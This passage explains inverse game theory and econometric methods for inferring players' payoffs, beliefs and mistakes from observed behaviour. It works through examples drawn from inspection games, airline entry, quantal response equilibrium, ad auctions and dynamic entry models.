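But −30 and −10 also fit, describing a peculiar worker who gains 30 from shirking under inspection and loses 10 from shirking unseen. The two kinds of worker behave identically until the firm raises the penalty by 40. The ordinary worker then still shirks 25% of the time, but the peculiar worker stops, because shirking now means losing 10 whether or not the manager inspects.

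Payoffs of zero for every outcome also fit any observed play. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* that any behaviour is an equilibrium if payoffs are constant. Observers have to rule out complete indifference by assumption, as with the shopper who finds all baskets equally good.

Computer scientists call the search for payoffs that explain observed play inverse game theory. Kevin Waugh, Brian Ziebart and Andrew Bagnell published an early treatment in 2011. They studied correlated equilibria, in which players may coordinate through a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and nobody gains by ignoring it. In 2015 Volodymyr Kuleshov and Okke Schrijvers asked when a computer can find payoffs that explain the observed play in a reasonable time, for games that have a compact description. For example, a driver's payoff may depend only on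 how many others use the same road, so the description need not list a payoff for every combination of routes.

### How much data the set requires

Real observers have to estimate the frequencies of play. Barbara and colleagues worked out how many rounds an observer must watch to estimate the feasible set for two players, with payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The estimate is accurate to within ε if every payoff table in the true set is within ε, in every entry, of some table in the estimated set, and vice versa.

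If the players are in an exact equilibrium, in some cases no amount of data is enough. Suppose Column always takes the same action and Row has two actions, a usual one and a rare one. If Row never takes the rare action, the usual one may have a payoff of 1 against −1 for the rare one, but if Row takes the rare action even once in a thousand rounds, the two payoffs must be equal. In the second case, an observer who watches 500 rounds has a 61% chance of never seeing the rare action, and would then include payoffs that are far from any in the true set. Watching longer would help here, but for any number of rounds, an action could be rare enough for the observer to miss it.

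Rarely played actions make the set of payoffs consistent with observed play unstable. Seeing such an action once changes the conclusion from "the usual actions are at least as good as this one" to "they are exactly as good", even though the frequencies have barely changed. A single mistake by a player would therefore count as proof of indifference.

The problem becomes solvable if the observer can assume that players take every action they use at least some minimum share *r* of the time. Let *k* be the number of actions each player has, and δ the accepted risk of missing the target accuracy. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of rounds required is

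log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − r)) + (k + log(1/δ)) / ε²

The first part is the number of rounds needed to see the rare actions. For a 95% chance of seeing a particular action at least once, an observer needs about 300 rounds if players take it 1% of the time, and about 3,000 if they take it 0.1% of the time. The second part is the number of rounds needed to measure the frequencies precisely. Halving ε quadruples this number.

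Another option is to assume only an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than some tolerance *t* by switching to another action. Suppose *t* is 0.2 and Row takes the rare action 5% of the time. Even if that action is worth 2 less than the usual one, taking it costs Row only 0.1 on average, which is within the tolerance. The rare action then no longer forces the two payoffs to be equal. For small ε, the number of rounds required is roughly

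(k + log(1/δ)) / (ε² × t)

so halving the tolerance doubles the data needed. A generous tolerance makes the set easier to estimate, but it also admits more payoffs.

Barbara and colleagues proved that no method can work with substantially fewer rounds in the worst case, and that a very simple method does about as well as possible. The simple method records how often each player takes each action, then returns every payoff table for which those frequencies would be an equilibrium. The proofs assume that both players keep the same strategies throughout, so they do not cover players who are still learning.

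### One set of payoffs, several outcomes

In the cases so far, many different payoffs could explain one pattern of play. A single set of payoffs can also lead to several patterns. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 30, but if both enter, each loses 20. A firm that stays out earns nothing.

The game has three equilibria. In one, only the first firm enters, because the second would lose 20 by joining it. In another, only the second enters, for the same reason. The third is a mixed equilibrium in which each firm enters with probability 60%, so both enter 36% of the time, exactly one enters 48% of the time, and neither enters 16% of the time. Even an economist who knew these payoffs exactly could not predict how often each outcome should occur, because the payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the firms play.

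Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls such models incomplete because they predict several possible outcomes without specifying how one is selected. To estimate payoffs, economists often add a rule that selects one, such as that the more profitable firm always enters first. If the rule is wrong, the estimates may be wrong too.

In 2003 Elie Tamer showed that economists can do without such a rule if they accept inequalities in place of exact predictions. The following example uses invented numbers. Airlines A and B each decide whether to serve a route. Alone on a route, either airline earns 80 before fixed costs. Competition reduces A's earnings by *dA* and B's by *dB*. Each airline's fixed cost on a route is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, independently of the other's. The airlines know both costs, but the economist knows neither. The economist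 observes these shares of routes:

| Who serves the route | Share of routes |
|---|---|
| Both | 16% |
| Only A | 48% |
| Only B | 32% |
| Neither | 4% |

Both airlines enter if each can cover its cost despite the competition. The probability of this is (80 − dA)/100 × (80 − dB)/100, which must equal 16%. Many pairs of dA and dB satisfy this equation. The information the other rows add depends on the contested routes, where either airline could make money alone but both would lose money together. Each contested route has two pure-strategy equilibria, one with each airline as the only entrant, and the model does not determine which one occurs.

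If A gets every contested route, the figures imply that *dA* and *dB* are both 40. The airlines are then identical, and A serves more routes alone only because it gets every route that either could serve alone. If B gets every contested route, *dA* is 20 and *dB* is about 53. Other divisions give values in between. The economist can therefore conclude that competition costs A between 20 and 40 and B between 40 and 53. Assuming an even division would have given exact values of 29 and 49, but the precision would come from the assumption. The bounds still show that competition hurts B at least as much as A.

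Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*, applied this approach to the US airline industry. Earlier studies of entry had restricted how airlines could differ or had assumed a rule for choosing between equilibria. Ciliberto and Tamer let each airline have its own effect on each rival's profits, and looked for all the parameter values whose predictions were compatible with the observed pattern of entry. They found that an airline reduces its competitors' profits more where it has a larger presence at the airport. Their bounds were also narrow enough to predict that airlines would serve more markets from Dallas Love Field if Congress repealed the Wright Amendment, a law that restricted flights from that airport.

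Payoffs inferred from entry also affect other estimates. Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer (2020), in *Market Structure and Competition in Airline Markets*, modelled entry and ticket prices together. Airlines choose the routes that suit them, so economists don't observe an airline's prices on a random sample of routes. Ciliberto and colleagues found that ignoring this distorts estimates of how strongly passengers respond to price. All these models treat entry as a single decision, although a firm may enter, leave and return.

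Sometimes economists can narrow bounds to a single value by using a variable that affects one player's payoff directly and the other's only through the first player's behaviour. Liu, Vuong and Xu (2018), in *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types*, studied games in which each player has private information and makes a yes-or-no choice. They showed that without further restrictions such a game can explain almost any pattern of choices. If the private information is unrelated to the observed influences on payoffs, some patterns become impossible, but the set of feasible payoffs is still unbounded. With suitable variables of this kind for each player, the payoffs can be recovered except for their zero point and unit. A tax that only airline A pays could be such a variable. If B enters more routes after the tax goes up, the increase shows how much A's presence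 had been deterring B.

### Choosing one payoff from the set

Some uses of inverse game theory require a single answer. A regulator simulating a merger, for instance, has to put specific numbers into the model. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose one.

Waugh and his co-authors used the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the probability distribution that is spread most evenly over the possibilities while fitting what is known. If a firm picks one of three options 40% of the time and nothing else is known, the principle gives the other two 30% each. Waugh and his co-authors applied it to equilibria, choosing the most even behaviour compatible with the feasible payoffs. This is useful for forecasting because it avoids reading patterns into the data, but it gives no reason to think any one feasible payoff is closer to the truth than another.

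Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Game Theory*, choose a payoff directly. They assume that each player's payoff is a weighted sum of known quantities and look for the weights. Every observation rules out some weights, and the rest form a cone. Cui and colleagues select the incenter, the direction inside the cone that is furthest from its boundary. Small errors in the data move the boundary slightly, and the incenter is the choice least likely to end up outside it.

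Suppose a manager cares about profit and market share, and we infer from past decisions that the manager values a point of market share at between 1,000 and 3,000 euros of profit. If we measure profit in thousands of euros and draw the two weights as an arrow, its angle from the profit axis lies between 45 and 71.6 degrees. The incenter is halfway, at 58.3 degrees, which makes a point of market share worth about 1,620 euros. Measuring profit in hundreds of euros would give about 1,500 euros, and in tens of thousands about 1,980. Payoffs have no natural unit, so the estimate depends on the units we choose, but it always lies within the range the data allow.

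Cui and colleagues tested their method on simulated games in which they knew the true weights. In a market where two firms set prices, the average distance between the estimated and true weights was 0.66, compared with 0.98 for the best alternative method. In a market where three firms chose quantities, the distances were 0.56 and 1.09. These figures are for a version that also uses prior knowledge of the game's structure, but the basic version beat the alternatives too. The simulated firms played exact equilibria and had payoffs of the form the method assumed. The method can handle players who only approximately maximise their payoffs, but real firms' payoffs might not have the assumed form.

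The most common approach is to restrict payoffs to a formula with a few unknown numbers. Goktas and colleagues describe the search for those numbers as a contest in which one side proposes payoffs and the other looks for the deviation that would have been most profitable for the players given those payoffs. The search succeeds when no deviation is profitable. They used it to predict prices in Spanish electricity markets and did better than ARIMA, a standard statistical method of forecasting from past values. Good forecasts don't show that the payoffs are correct, though, since different payoffs can lead to the same prices.

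Maddux, Pagan and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Behaviour Estimation in Parametric Games*, give an example in which two firms set prices to maximise revenue and each firm's sales depend on both prices. In a simplified version, the first firm sells

A − B × own price + rival's price

Suppose the firm charges 6 when its rival charges 2. Revenue is highest at a price of 6 only if *A* = 12*B* − 2, so the possible values of *A* and *B* form a line. If the firm also charges 8 when the rival charges 6, then *A* must equal 16*B* − 6 as well, which gives *B* = 1 and *A* = 10. These two observations identify the payoffs, provided the formula is right. When no values fit the data exactly, Maddux and colleagues find all those that come closest, and there may still be more than one solution.

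This result depends as much on the formula as on the prices. If the firm maximises profit and each unit costs 2 to make, the same two prices imply that *A* is 8. We cannot tell from prices alone which explanation is right, and the first gives a single answer only because it assumes that the firm ignores costs. Molinari recalls that the econometricians Koopmans and Reiersøl warned in 1950 against choosing a model because it makes the quantity of interest identifiable. Sales figures would help more here than a stronger assumption, because when the two prices rise, a revenue-maximising firm's sales go from 6 to 8 and a profit-maximising firm's go from 4 to 6.

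## Separating payoffs from beliefs and mistakes

Economists who estimate payoffs from one-shot play mostly assume that players know how the others behave and respond to it almost perfectly. When players don't, their mistaken beliefs or choices bias the estimated payoffs. In the inspection game, for instance, suppose shirking saves a worker 10, getting caught costs 40, and the manager inspects on half of all days. The average penalty for shirking is then 20, so shirking leaves the worker 10 worse off than working. If the worker shirks anyway, an economist who assumes the choice was correct will overestimate the payoff from shirking.

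As with the shop that cut its price, different payoffs or beliefs could explain this. The worker may find the job so tiring that shirking really saves 25, or may believe that the manager inspects only one day in five. Or the worker may have the payoffs and beliefs we assumed and have made a mistake, meaning a choice that was not the best one given them. Publishing the inspection rate would stop a worker from shirking if they had underestimated it, but not if they find the job exhausting.

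### Better actions are more likely, but not certain

In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes. The model adds a random error to each action's expected payoff, and the player takes the action with the highest total. Players are therefore more likely, but not certain, to choose better actions. They still have correct beliefs about how often the others choose each action, mistakes included, and their expected payoffs are based on those beliefs.

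Most applications use the logit form, in which the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A) = e^(λU(A)) / (e^(λU(A)) + e^(λU(B)))

*U* is the expected payoff and λ is the player's precision. With a precision of zero, the player chooses at random. As precision grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(P(A)/P(B)) = λ × (U(A) − U(B))

The left side is the log odds of choosing A, which an observer can estimate from the record. If a player chooses A 73% of the time, the log odds are about 1, so precision times the payoff difference is also about 1. A precision of 1 with a difference of 1 fits, and so does a precision of 0.1 with a difference of 10. More observations of the same choice would make the 73% estimate more accurate, but they wouldn't show which combination is right.

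For one person facing one choice, this may seem harmless, since payoffs have no natural unit anyway. But if a second person chooses A 88% of the time, the log odds are 2, and we cannot tell whether this person cares twice as much or is twice as precise. The predictions also differ once somebody adds a known amount to one of the options. Here is what happens if payoffs are in euros and we pay 5 euros for choosing B:

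| Precision | Payoff difference | Chance of A | Chance of A with the bonus for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 73% | 62% |

Paying the bonus would therefore separate the two explanations, as long as each euro is worth the same to the player and the payment doesn't change the player's precision.

Allowing for mistakes can also reverse conclusions about incentives. In the Nash equilibrium of the inspection game, the worker shirks on 25% of days whatever the penalty. If both players instead make logit choices with a precision of 0.1, a penalty of 40 leads the worker to shirk on 26% of days and the manager to inspect on 51%. Doubling the penalty to 80 cuts shirking to 9% and inspections to 42%. An observer who saw the 51% inspection rate and assumed a Nash equilibrium would conclude that the penalty was only about twice what shirking saves, when it is four times as much.

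### A model that can fit anything

Quantal response equilibrium has often fitted experimental data much better than Nash equilibrium. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) asked how much that fit supports the model. They proved that, without strong restrictions on the errors, the model can fit any behaviour in any single game, provided players take every action at least occasionally. This is true even if the errors average zero and are independent across actions.

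In a simple case of their construction, a player chooses A 90% of the time even though A is worth 10 less than B. The player judges B correctly, but overvalues A by 12 with probability 90% and undervalues it by 108 with probability 10%. These errors average zero, since 0.9 × 12 = 0.1 × 108. A seems to be worth 2 more than B 90% of the time, so the model fits the player's choices perfectly even though the player usually takes the worse action.

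Researchers usually exclude such cases by assuming that the errors for all actions are independent and have the same distribution. Players must then be more likely to choose better actions, so a player who chooses A 90% of the time contradicts the model. The logit form is stricter, and in games with several actions it can rule out most patterns of play. But researchers choose these restrictions and have sometimes relaxed them after a poor fit. Haile and colleagues mention one experiment in which the logit model failed when both players had the same precision, so the experimenters proposed letting precision differ between them. In another, a model with independent errors and a common distribution did not fit until the researchers added risk aversion.

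The errors are also ambiguous, since they could be slips in calculation or parts of the payoff that the researcher left out. For example, a worker who seems to shirk by mistake on sunny days may enjoy being in the sun.

Haile and colleagues recommended testing the model across related games, with restrictions on how the errors may change from one game to the next. In the example, suppose we raise B's payoff by 3 and the errors stay the same. A is now worth 13 less than B, so an overestimate of 12 is no longer enough and the player should never choose A. If the player still chooses A half the time, the explanation fails.

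Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Palfrey answered the criticism by setting out general conditions on noisy choice instead of assuming a particular error distribution. A player must choose better actions more often than worse ones, and must choose an action more often when its payoff rises and nothing else changes. Friedman and Ward (2020) note in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* that data can refute this version, and they test its conditions directly.

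### What a normalisation assumes

An observer who knows the precision can use mistakes to learn about payoffs. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. In its example, one of the follower's actions always has a payoff of 0.9 and the other always has a payoff of 1. If the follower never errs, the observer learns only which action is worse, but if the follower sometimes takes the worse action, the observer can infer how much worse it is from how often that happens.

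Wu and colleagues take the precision from earlier experiments with people. One estimate is 7.6, for payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, and others range from 4 to 16. If the true payoff difference between the follower's two actions is 0.1, a follower with a precision of 7.6 would take the worse action about 32% of the time. From that rate, an observer who assumed a precision of 4 would infer a difference of 0.19, and one who assumed 16 would infer 0.05.

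*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses quantal response equilibrium to recover payoffs in zero-sum games. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) points out that this method needs a known precision, and proposes a way to estimate precision and payoffs together. It assumes that payoffs are a weighted sum of known features of the outcome. The data determine only the product of each weight and the precision, so the paper separates the two by fixing the overall size of the weights, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares.

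Suppose there are two features and the data give 3 and 4. The size of this pair is √(9 + 16) = 5. If we assume the true weights have size 1, they are 0.6 and 0.8, and the precision is 5. If we assume they have size 5, they are 3 and 4, and the precision is 1. In either case, the second weight is a third larger than the first. Virk and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where they assumed sizes from a tenth of the true size to ten times the true size. The relative weights stayed accurate, while the estimated noise was wrong in proportion to the error in the assumed size.

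The normalisation therefore assumes that we already know how much is at stake for the players. This is harmless if we only want to know which features matter most to one group, but it matters when we compare groups. If a second group's data give 6 and 8, we would conclude that its members are twice as precise, when they may just care twice as much about the game. The method also works only if play isn't uniformly random and the features vary enough to tell the weights apart.

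### One behaviour, many rewards and planners

Precision describes only one way that people fall short of the best choice. They also forget, procrastinate and misjudge odds, and these errors don't average out. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer without knowing which errors a person makes. They were concerned with machines that learn what people want by watching them. Hausman had argued that any choice fits any preference, given suitable beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion, that behaviour fits any preference if the person is assumed to have a suitable way of choosing.

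Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees neither. Even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, every reward function is consistent with that behaviour, because for each one some planner would produce it.

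Consider a man who buys cigarettes every morning. Among the possible explanations are these:

- He wants to smoke and is good at getting what he wants.
- He hates smoking and reliably does the opposite of what he wants.
- He wants nothing at all and follows a fixed routine.
- He wants to quit but gives in to craving.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the man's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The fixed-routine explanation nearly reaches this limit, because it consists of the behaviour plus a reward of zero everywhere. So does the explanation that he wants exactly what he does at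 each moment, because its reward function is just a list of his actions.

His friends might give the last explanation, but it probably needs a longer program because it must specify what he wants, how craving affects him and when he gives in to it, which is more than his behaviour alone reveals. If we prefer simpler programs, we will therefore tend to choose the empty explanations over the sensible one. We also can't use simplicity to rule out the opposite of any explanation. If we reverse everything a person wants and have the planner pursue the reverse of what it is given, the behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer.

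Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is shortest. They argue that their result holds for reasonable languages, although nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also show that whatever a machine does on a person's behalf, the result would be at least half as bad as the worst possible one under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

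But real observers have evidence about planners as well as behaviour. We know that people can look only a few moves ahead in chess, so a player who misses a winning move probably didn't want to lose. Eric Johnson's bargaining software gave direct evidence of this kind by recording what subjects looked at. Researchers can also give people tasks with a known goal, such as finding the shortest route for a cash prize, and see which errors they make. If people make the same errors elsewhere, researchers can allow for them when inferring unknown goals. Armstrong and Mindermann cite early work on learning planners from examples.

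This reply does not refute the theorem. To learn a planner from a task with a cash prize, we must assume that people want the cash and that they plan the same way outside the laboratory. A sufficiently perverse planner could also produce misleading eye movements and false statements. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and say that some are unavoidable. They add that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests that people already share many of these assumptions. The theorem shows that inference needs assumptions about the planner, but these can be much weaker than perfect rationality. We made one such assumption when we inferred that the woman who always chose cake over a painful death preferred cake.

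### Changing one player's payoffs

Beliefs are easier to separate from payoffs, because an experimenter can change one without the other. Experimenters used to assume either that subjects valued only money, and infer their beliefs, or that their beliefs were correct, and infer how they valued money. *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data* (Aguirregabiria and Xie, 2016) avoids both assumptions, building on an argument by Victor Aguirregabiria and Arvind Magesan. The paper uses experiments that change only one player's payoffs. If the other player then behaves differently, that player's beliefs must have changed.

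Suppose Row chooses up or down while Column chooses left or right. In three games, Row's payoffs are identical but Column's differ. With logit errors, Row's log odds of choosing up are

a + b × (Row's belief that Column will go left)

The numbers *a* and *b* depend only on Row's payoffs and precision, so they are the same in all three games. Imagine these results:

| Game | Column goes left | Row goes up | Row's log odds |
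|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 27% | −1 |
| 2 | 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 62% | 0.5 |

Row's log odds rise by 1 between the first two games and by 0.5 between the last two, so Row's belief must rise half as much the second time. But Column's behaviour changes by 20 percentage points both times, so Row's beliefs cannot be right in all three games, whatever Row's payoffs are.

The test can miss errors. If Row's log odds had been −1, 0 and 1, correct beliefs would have fitted, but so would beliefs of 30%, 40% and 50%. Even when the test detects an error, it doesn't reveal the payoffs. For that, Aguirregabiria and Xie need two further restrictions, such as assuming that beliefs are correct in two of the games. The estimate of *b*, the effect of Column's move on Row's payoff, then depends on which two games they choose. If Row is right in games 1 and 2, *b* is 5 and Row believed in game 3 that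 Column would go left 50% of the time. If Row is right in games 2 and 3 instead, *b* is 2.5 and Row was certain in game 1 that Column would not go left.

Aguirregabiria and Xie applied the method to an existing matching pennies experiment, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. They found that players predicted each other well. In a coordination experiment, players were too optimistic about coordination when it was hard and too pessimistic when it was easy. Each extra unit of money also gave subjects more utility than the last when amounts were small and less when they were large, which the standard formulas for risk aversion don't allow.

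The method assumes that Row cares only about Row's own money. If Row dislikes inequality, changing Column's payoffs also changes Row's. Outside the laboratory, researchers have to find a suitable change instead of making one. The tax that only airline A pays could also serve this purpose, since B's response to it would be informative even if B misjudged how A would react.

### Asking players what they expect

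Manski's proposal to ask people for their expectations seems more direct. Friedman and Ward had subjects play simple games and report several times how likely they thought each of the opponent's actions was, without ever learning how anyone had played. Across five reports about the same game, the average subject's answers spanned 23 percentage points.

Learning cannot explain this, because subjects had nothing to learn from and most of their answers showed no trend. The answers were not just careless either, since changes in a subject's stated belief predicted changes in what that subject did. Friedman and Ward then estimated how each subject would have played with steady beliefs and, separately, without errors in choice. The two predictions differed from actual play by about the same amount, so wavering beliefs mattered roughly as much as errors in choice. Quantal response equilibrium assumes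 that beliefs are correct, so it attributes all of this noise to choice.

Their games also tested the general conditions on noisy choice. Player 1 chooses up or down, and player 2 chooses left or right. Player 1 gets *X* points for up against left, 20 for down against right, and nothing otherwise. The points are chances of winning a prize. If *X* is 80, up gives player 1 a better chance of winning than down whenever player 1 thinks left is more than 20% likely.

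As the theory requires, subjects chose an action more often when their own stated beliefs made it more attractive. But in every game there was a range of beliefs at which most subjects playing as player 1 chose the worse action. A subject who valued points by their square root would behave like this. With *X* at 80, such a subject would choose down until the chance of left exceeded 33%, which is the worse choice whenever that chance is between 20% and 33%. Risk aversion does not explain this, since subjects could only win the prize or not win it. An analyst who knew these subjects' beliefs but assumed that they usually chose the better action would still misread what they wanted.

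Aguirregabiria and Xie cite studies in which subjects' stated beliefs differed from those their actions implied, and one study in which asking for beliefs changed how people played. Beliefs may also be wrong in ways that depend on a player's role. Friedman and Ward found that player 2 greatly overestimated how strongly player 1 would respond to *X*, while player 1's beliefs were only slightly too cautious.

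### Assuming less than equilibrium

When researchers cannot question the players or change their payoffs, they can still assume less about how the players choose. Denis Nekipelov, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos did this in 2015 with data from Microsoft's auctions for search advertisements. Advertisers in these auctions bid repeatedly against changing rivals, so they may never settle into an equilibrium. Nekipelov and his co-authors assumed only that advertisers learn well enough to avoid lasting regret, where regret is how much more an advertiser would have earned by making the best single bid throughout.

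Suppose an advertiser got 1,000 clicks last month for 600 euros. A higher bid would have brought 1,200 clicks for 840 euros, and a lower one 700 clicks for 350. Let *v* be the value of a click to the advertiser. If the advertiser has no regret about either alternative,

1,000v − 600 ≥ 1,200v − 840, so v ≤ 1.20

1,000v − 600 ≥ 700v − 350, so v ≥ 0.83

A click is therefore worth between 83 cents and 1.20 euros. If we allow for regret of up to 30 euros a month, the range widens to between 73 cents and 1.35 euros. The observer doesn't need to know what the advertiser believed about rivals, but does need to know what other bids would have brought. Microsoft can work this out because it runs the auction. The observer also has to assume that a click is worth the same all month, and has to set a limit on regret. Without a limit, any value would fit, which is the same problem as in Armstrong and Mindermann's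 example of the man who does the opposite of what he wants.

Other alternatives to equilibrium can lead to very different conclusions. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (Kashaev and Salcedo, 2014) compares two accounts of firms deciding whether to enter a market. In one, the firms play a Nash equilibrium, and the more profitable firm enters if there is room for only one. In the other, firms are cautious, and both stay out whenever each would profit alone but lose money if both entered. With suitable payoffs, the two accounts predict exactly the same pattern of entry.

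They can predict different effects of a policy, though. Suppose a firm that enters alone earns 50 before costs, and two firms together earn nothing. Firm 1's cost is 55 and firm 2's is 30. Firm 1 will stay out, so firm 2 can safely enter. Then the government offers firm 1 a subsidy of 10 if it serves the market alone. Firm 1 could now make 5 alone, so firm 2 can no longer be sure of having the market to itself. Under Nash equilibrium one of them still enters, but cautious firms both stay out and the market loses its only supplier. Across many markets, such a subsidy can increase coverage but not reduce it under Nash equilibrium, whereas it may reduce coverage if firms are cautious.

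Kashaev and Salcedo show that researchers can tell such accounts apart if they observe something that affects each firm's profit separately and varies widely enough, such as the distance from a market to each firm's headquarters.

### What higher stakes change

The 5-euro bonus example assumed that a payment leaves precision unchanged. *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour* (Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves, 2020) tested what happens when stakes rise. The experiment was run online with 834 people in January 2020 and repeated with 880 others in January 2026. Each person made one paid decision. The points they earned in the game were their percentage chance of winning a prize of either 2.50 or 22 dollars, and those who did not win it received 2 dollars.

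Participants played one of two games. In the simpler one, a participant's points depended on both players' actions like this:

| Own action | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 | Opponent plays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Action 2 beats actions 3 and 4 whatever the opponent does. A participant who realises that the opponent also won't play 3 or 4 should choose action 1. The harder game needs one more step of this kind.

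Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves matched participants in one direction only, so that they could change one person's stakes without changing the opponent's behaviour. A participant playing for 22 dollars might knowingly face the recorded choice of someone who had played for 2.50 dollars against somebody else.

Higher stakes made participants less likely to choose an action that was worse than another whatever the opponent did, by 13 percentage points in the simpler game and 5 in the harder one. The share who reasoned all the way to action 1 in the simpler game rose by 20 points, but the share who reached the final answer in the harder game did not change. Participants with higher stakes took over 40% longer to decide. They also predicted their opponents somewhat better, although opponents with higher stakes were harder to predict.

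Both mistakes and beliefs depend on what is at stake. Winning added 50 cents in one condition and 20 dollars, or 40 times as much, in the other. At the higher stakes, the share of participants who chose the best action given their own stated beliefs rose from between 40% and 50% to between 60% and 70%. Nash equilibrium predicts no change, because higher stakes only rescale the payoffs. A logit model with a fixed precision per dollar predicts far too much change, since someone who chose the better of two actions 60% of the time at the low stakes should have chosen it almost every time at the high ones.

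An analyst who estimates precision in a low-stakes experiment and applies it to large sums would therefore expect too few mistakes, and would attribute the excess to unusual preferences. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves also warn against extending their own results to very large stakes. In some memory and reasoning tasks, people did worse when they could win a month's salary or more.

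## Inferring payoffs from behaviour over time

A firm that opens a shop today can keep running it without paying to enter the market again, or sell the premises if trade is poor. These later options limit what an observer can learn from the decision to open, though models that treat entry as a one-shot game leave them out. The firm may expect a good first year, or it may accept a bad one to be well placed later.

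Economists call the firm's position its state. They also use a discount factor, β, which is the value today of one euro received next period. In state *s*, an action *a* is worth

u(s, a) + β × E[V(s′)]

Here *u* is today's payoff, *s′* is next period's state, and *V* is the value of being in that state if the firm chooses as well as it can from then on. An incentive is now the difference between two such totals. Behaviour can reveal that difference, but not how much of it comes from today and how much from later. Suppose β is 0.9, and entering loses the firm 17 today but puts it in a state worth 30 next period. The total is −17 + 0.9 × 30 = 10. A firm that loses 26 today and reaches a state worth 40 has the same total, because −26 + 0.9 × 40 = 10.

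### A change in payoffs that affects no choice

We can construct such pairs for any problem of this kind. Give every state a number *h(s)*, as large or small as we like, and add to each payoff

h(s) − β × E[h(s′)]

In the first period, this adds *h* of the current state and subtracts β times *h* of the next state. In the second period, it adds *h* of that next state, which is worth β times as much today, so the two terms cancel. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only *h* of the state the firm starts in. The value of every plan therefore changes by the same amount, so the firm has no reason to choose differently.

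Take a firm that is either in or out of a market, with β = 0.9, h(in) = 10 and h(out) = 0:

| What the firm does | Calculation | Change in today's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0 − 0.9 × 0 | 0 |
| Enters | 0 − 0.9 × 10 | −9 |
| Stays in | 10 − 0.9 × 10 | +1 |
| Leaves | 10 − 0.9 × 0 | +10 |

Entry now costs 9 more, each period of staying pays 1 more and leaving pays 10 more. A firm that enters and leaves a period later loses 9 and then gains 10, which is worth 9 at the time of entry. A firm that enters and stays for good loses 9 and then gains 1 every period, and those gains together are also worth 9 at the time of entry. A firm that is already in the market gains exactly 10 from every plan.

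If payoffs also have a random part, the frequencies of entry and exit in each state don't change either, because they depend only on differences between totals.

Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, showed what this means for studies of real markets. Economists can often estimate a firm's revenue and variable costs from prices and sales. They then use entry and exit to estimate the fixed cost of each period in the market, the cost of entering and the value of whatever the firm can sell when it leaves. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki proved that this is one unknown too many. Suppose a firm earns 5 a period before fixed costs. These three accounts imply the same behaviour:

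| | Account A | Account B | Account C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per period | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Entry cost | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Exit value | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The change described above, from A to B, raises the entry cost by 10 and a new entrant's first-period earnings by 1, so entering costs 9 more overall.

Researchers can still infer some combinations of these numbers from entry and exit. The entry cost minus the exit value is 20 in every account, which is what a firm would lose by entering and then exiting under the same conditions. To estimate the numbers separately, most researchers set either the exit value to zero, as in account A, or the fixed cost to zero, as in account C. They often call this a normalisation, but it can change the estimates of the other numbers. If account B is true, a researcher who sets the exit value to zero will underestimate the entry cost by a third.

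### From bus engines to machine learning

John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines is an early example of how economists deal with the problem. An operator decides whether to replace an engine, which costs more to run as its mileage rises. According to *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021), Rust assumed that a replacement costs the same at every mileage and set the running cost of a new engine to zero. Together, these assumptions were enough to recover the payoffs. The first assumption would be false if the operator could sell old engines for a price that fell with mileage.

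Rust in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, showed that economists cannot avoid assumptions of this kind. With two actions and ten bands of mileage, there are 20 payoffs to find, but the data contain only ten independent frequencies, because the chance of keeping an engine is one minus the chance of replacing it. That leaves ten numbers free, one for each band, matching the ten values of *h* to choose. This count already assumes that the economist knows the discount factor and the distribution of the random part of the payoff.

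Ten unrelated one-shot choices would also leave ten numbers free, but each number would add the same amount to the payoff of every action in its choice, so the differences between payoffs would not change. When choices affect the future, the amount added differs between actions. For the firm outside the market, it is −9 for entering and zero for staying out, so even the difference between today's payoffs is unknown.

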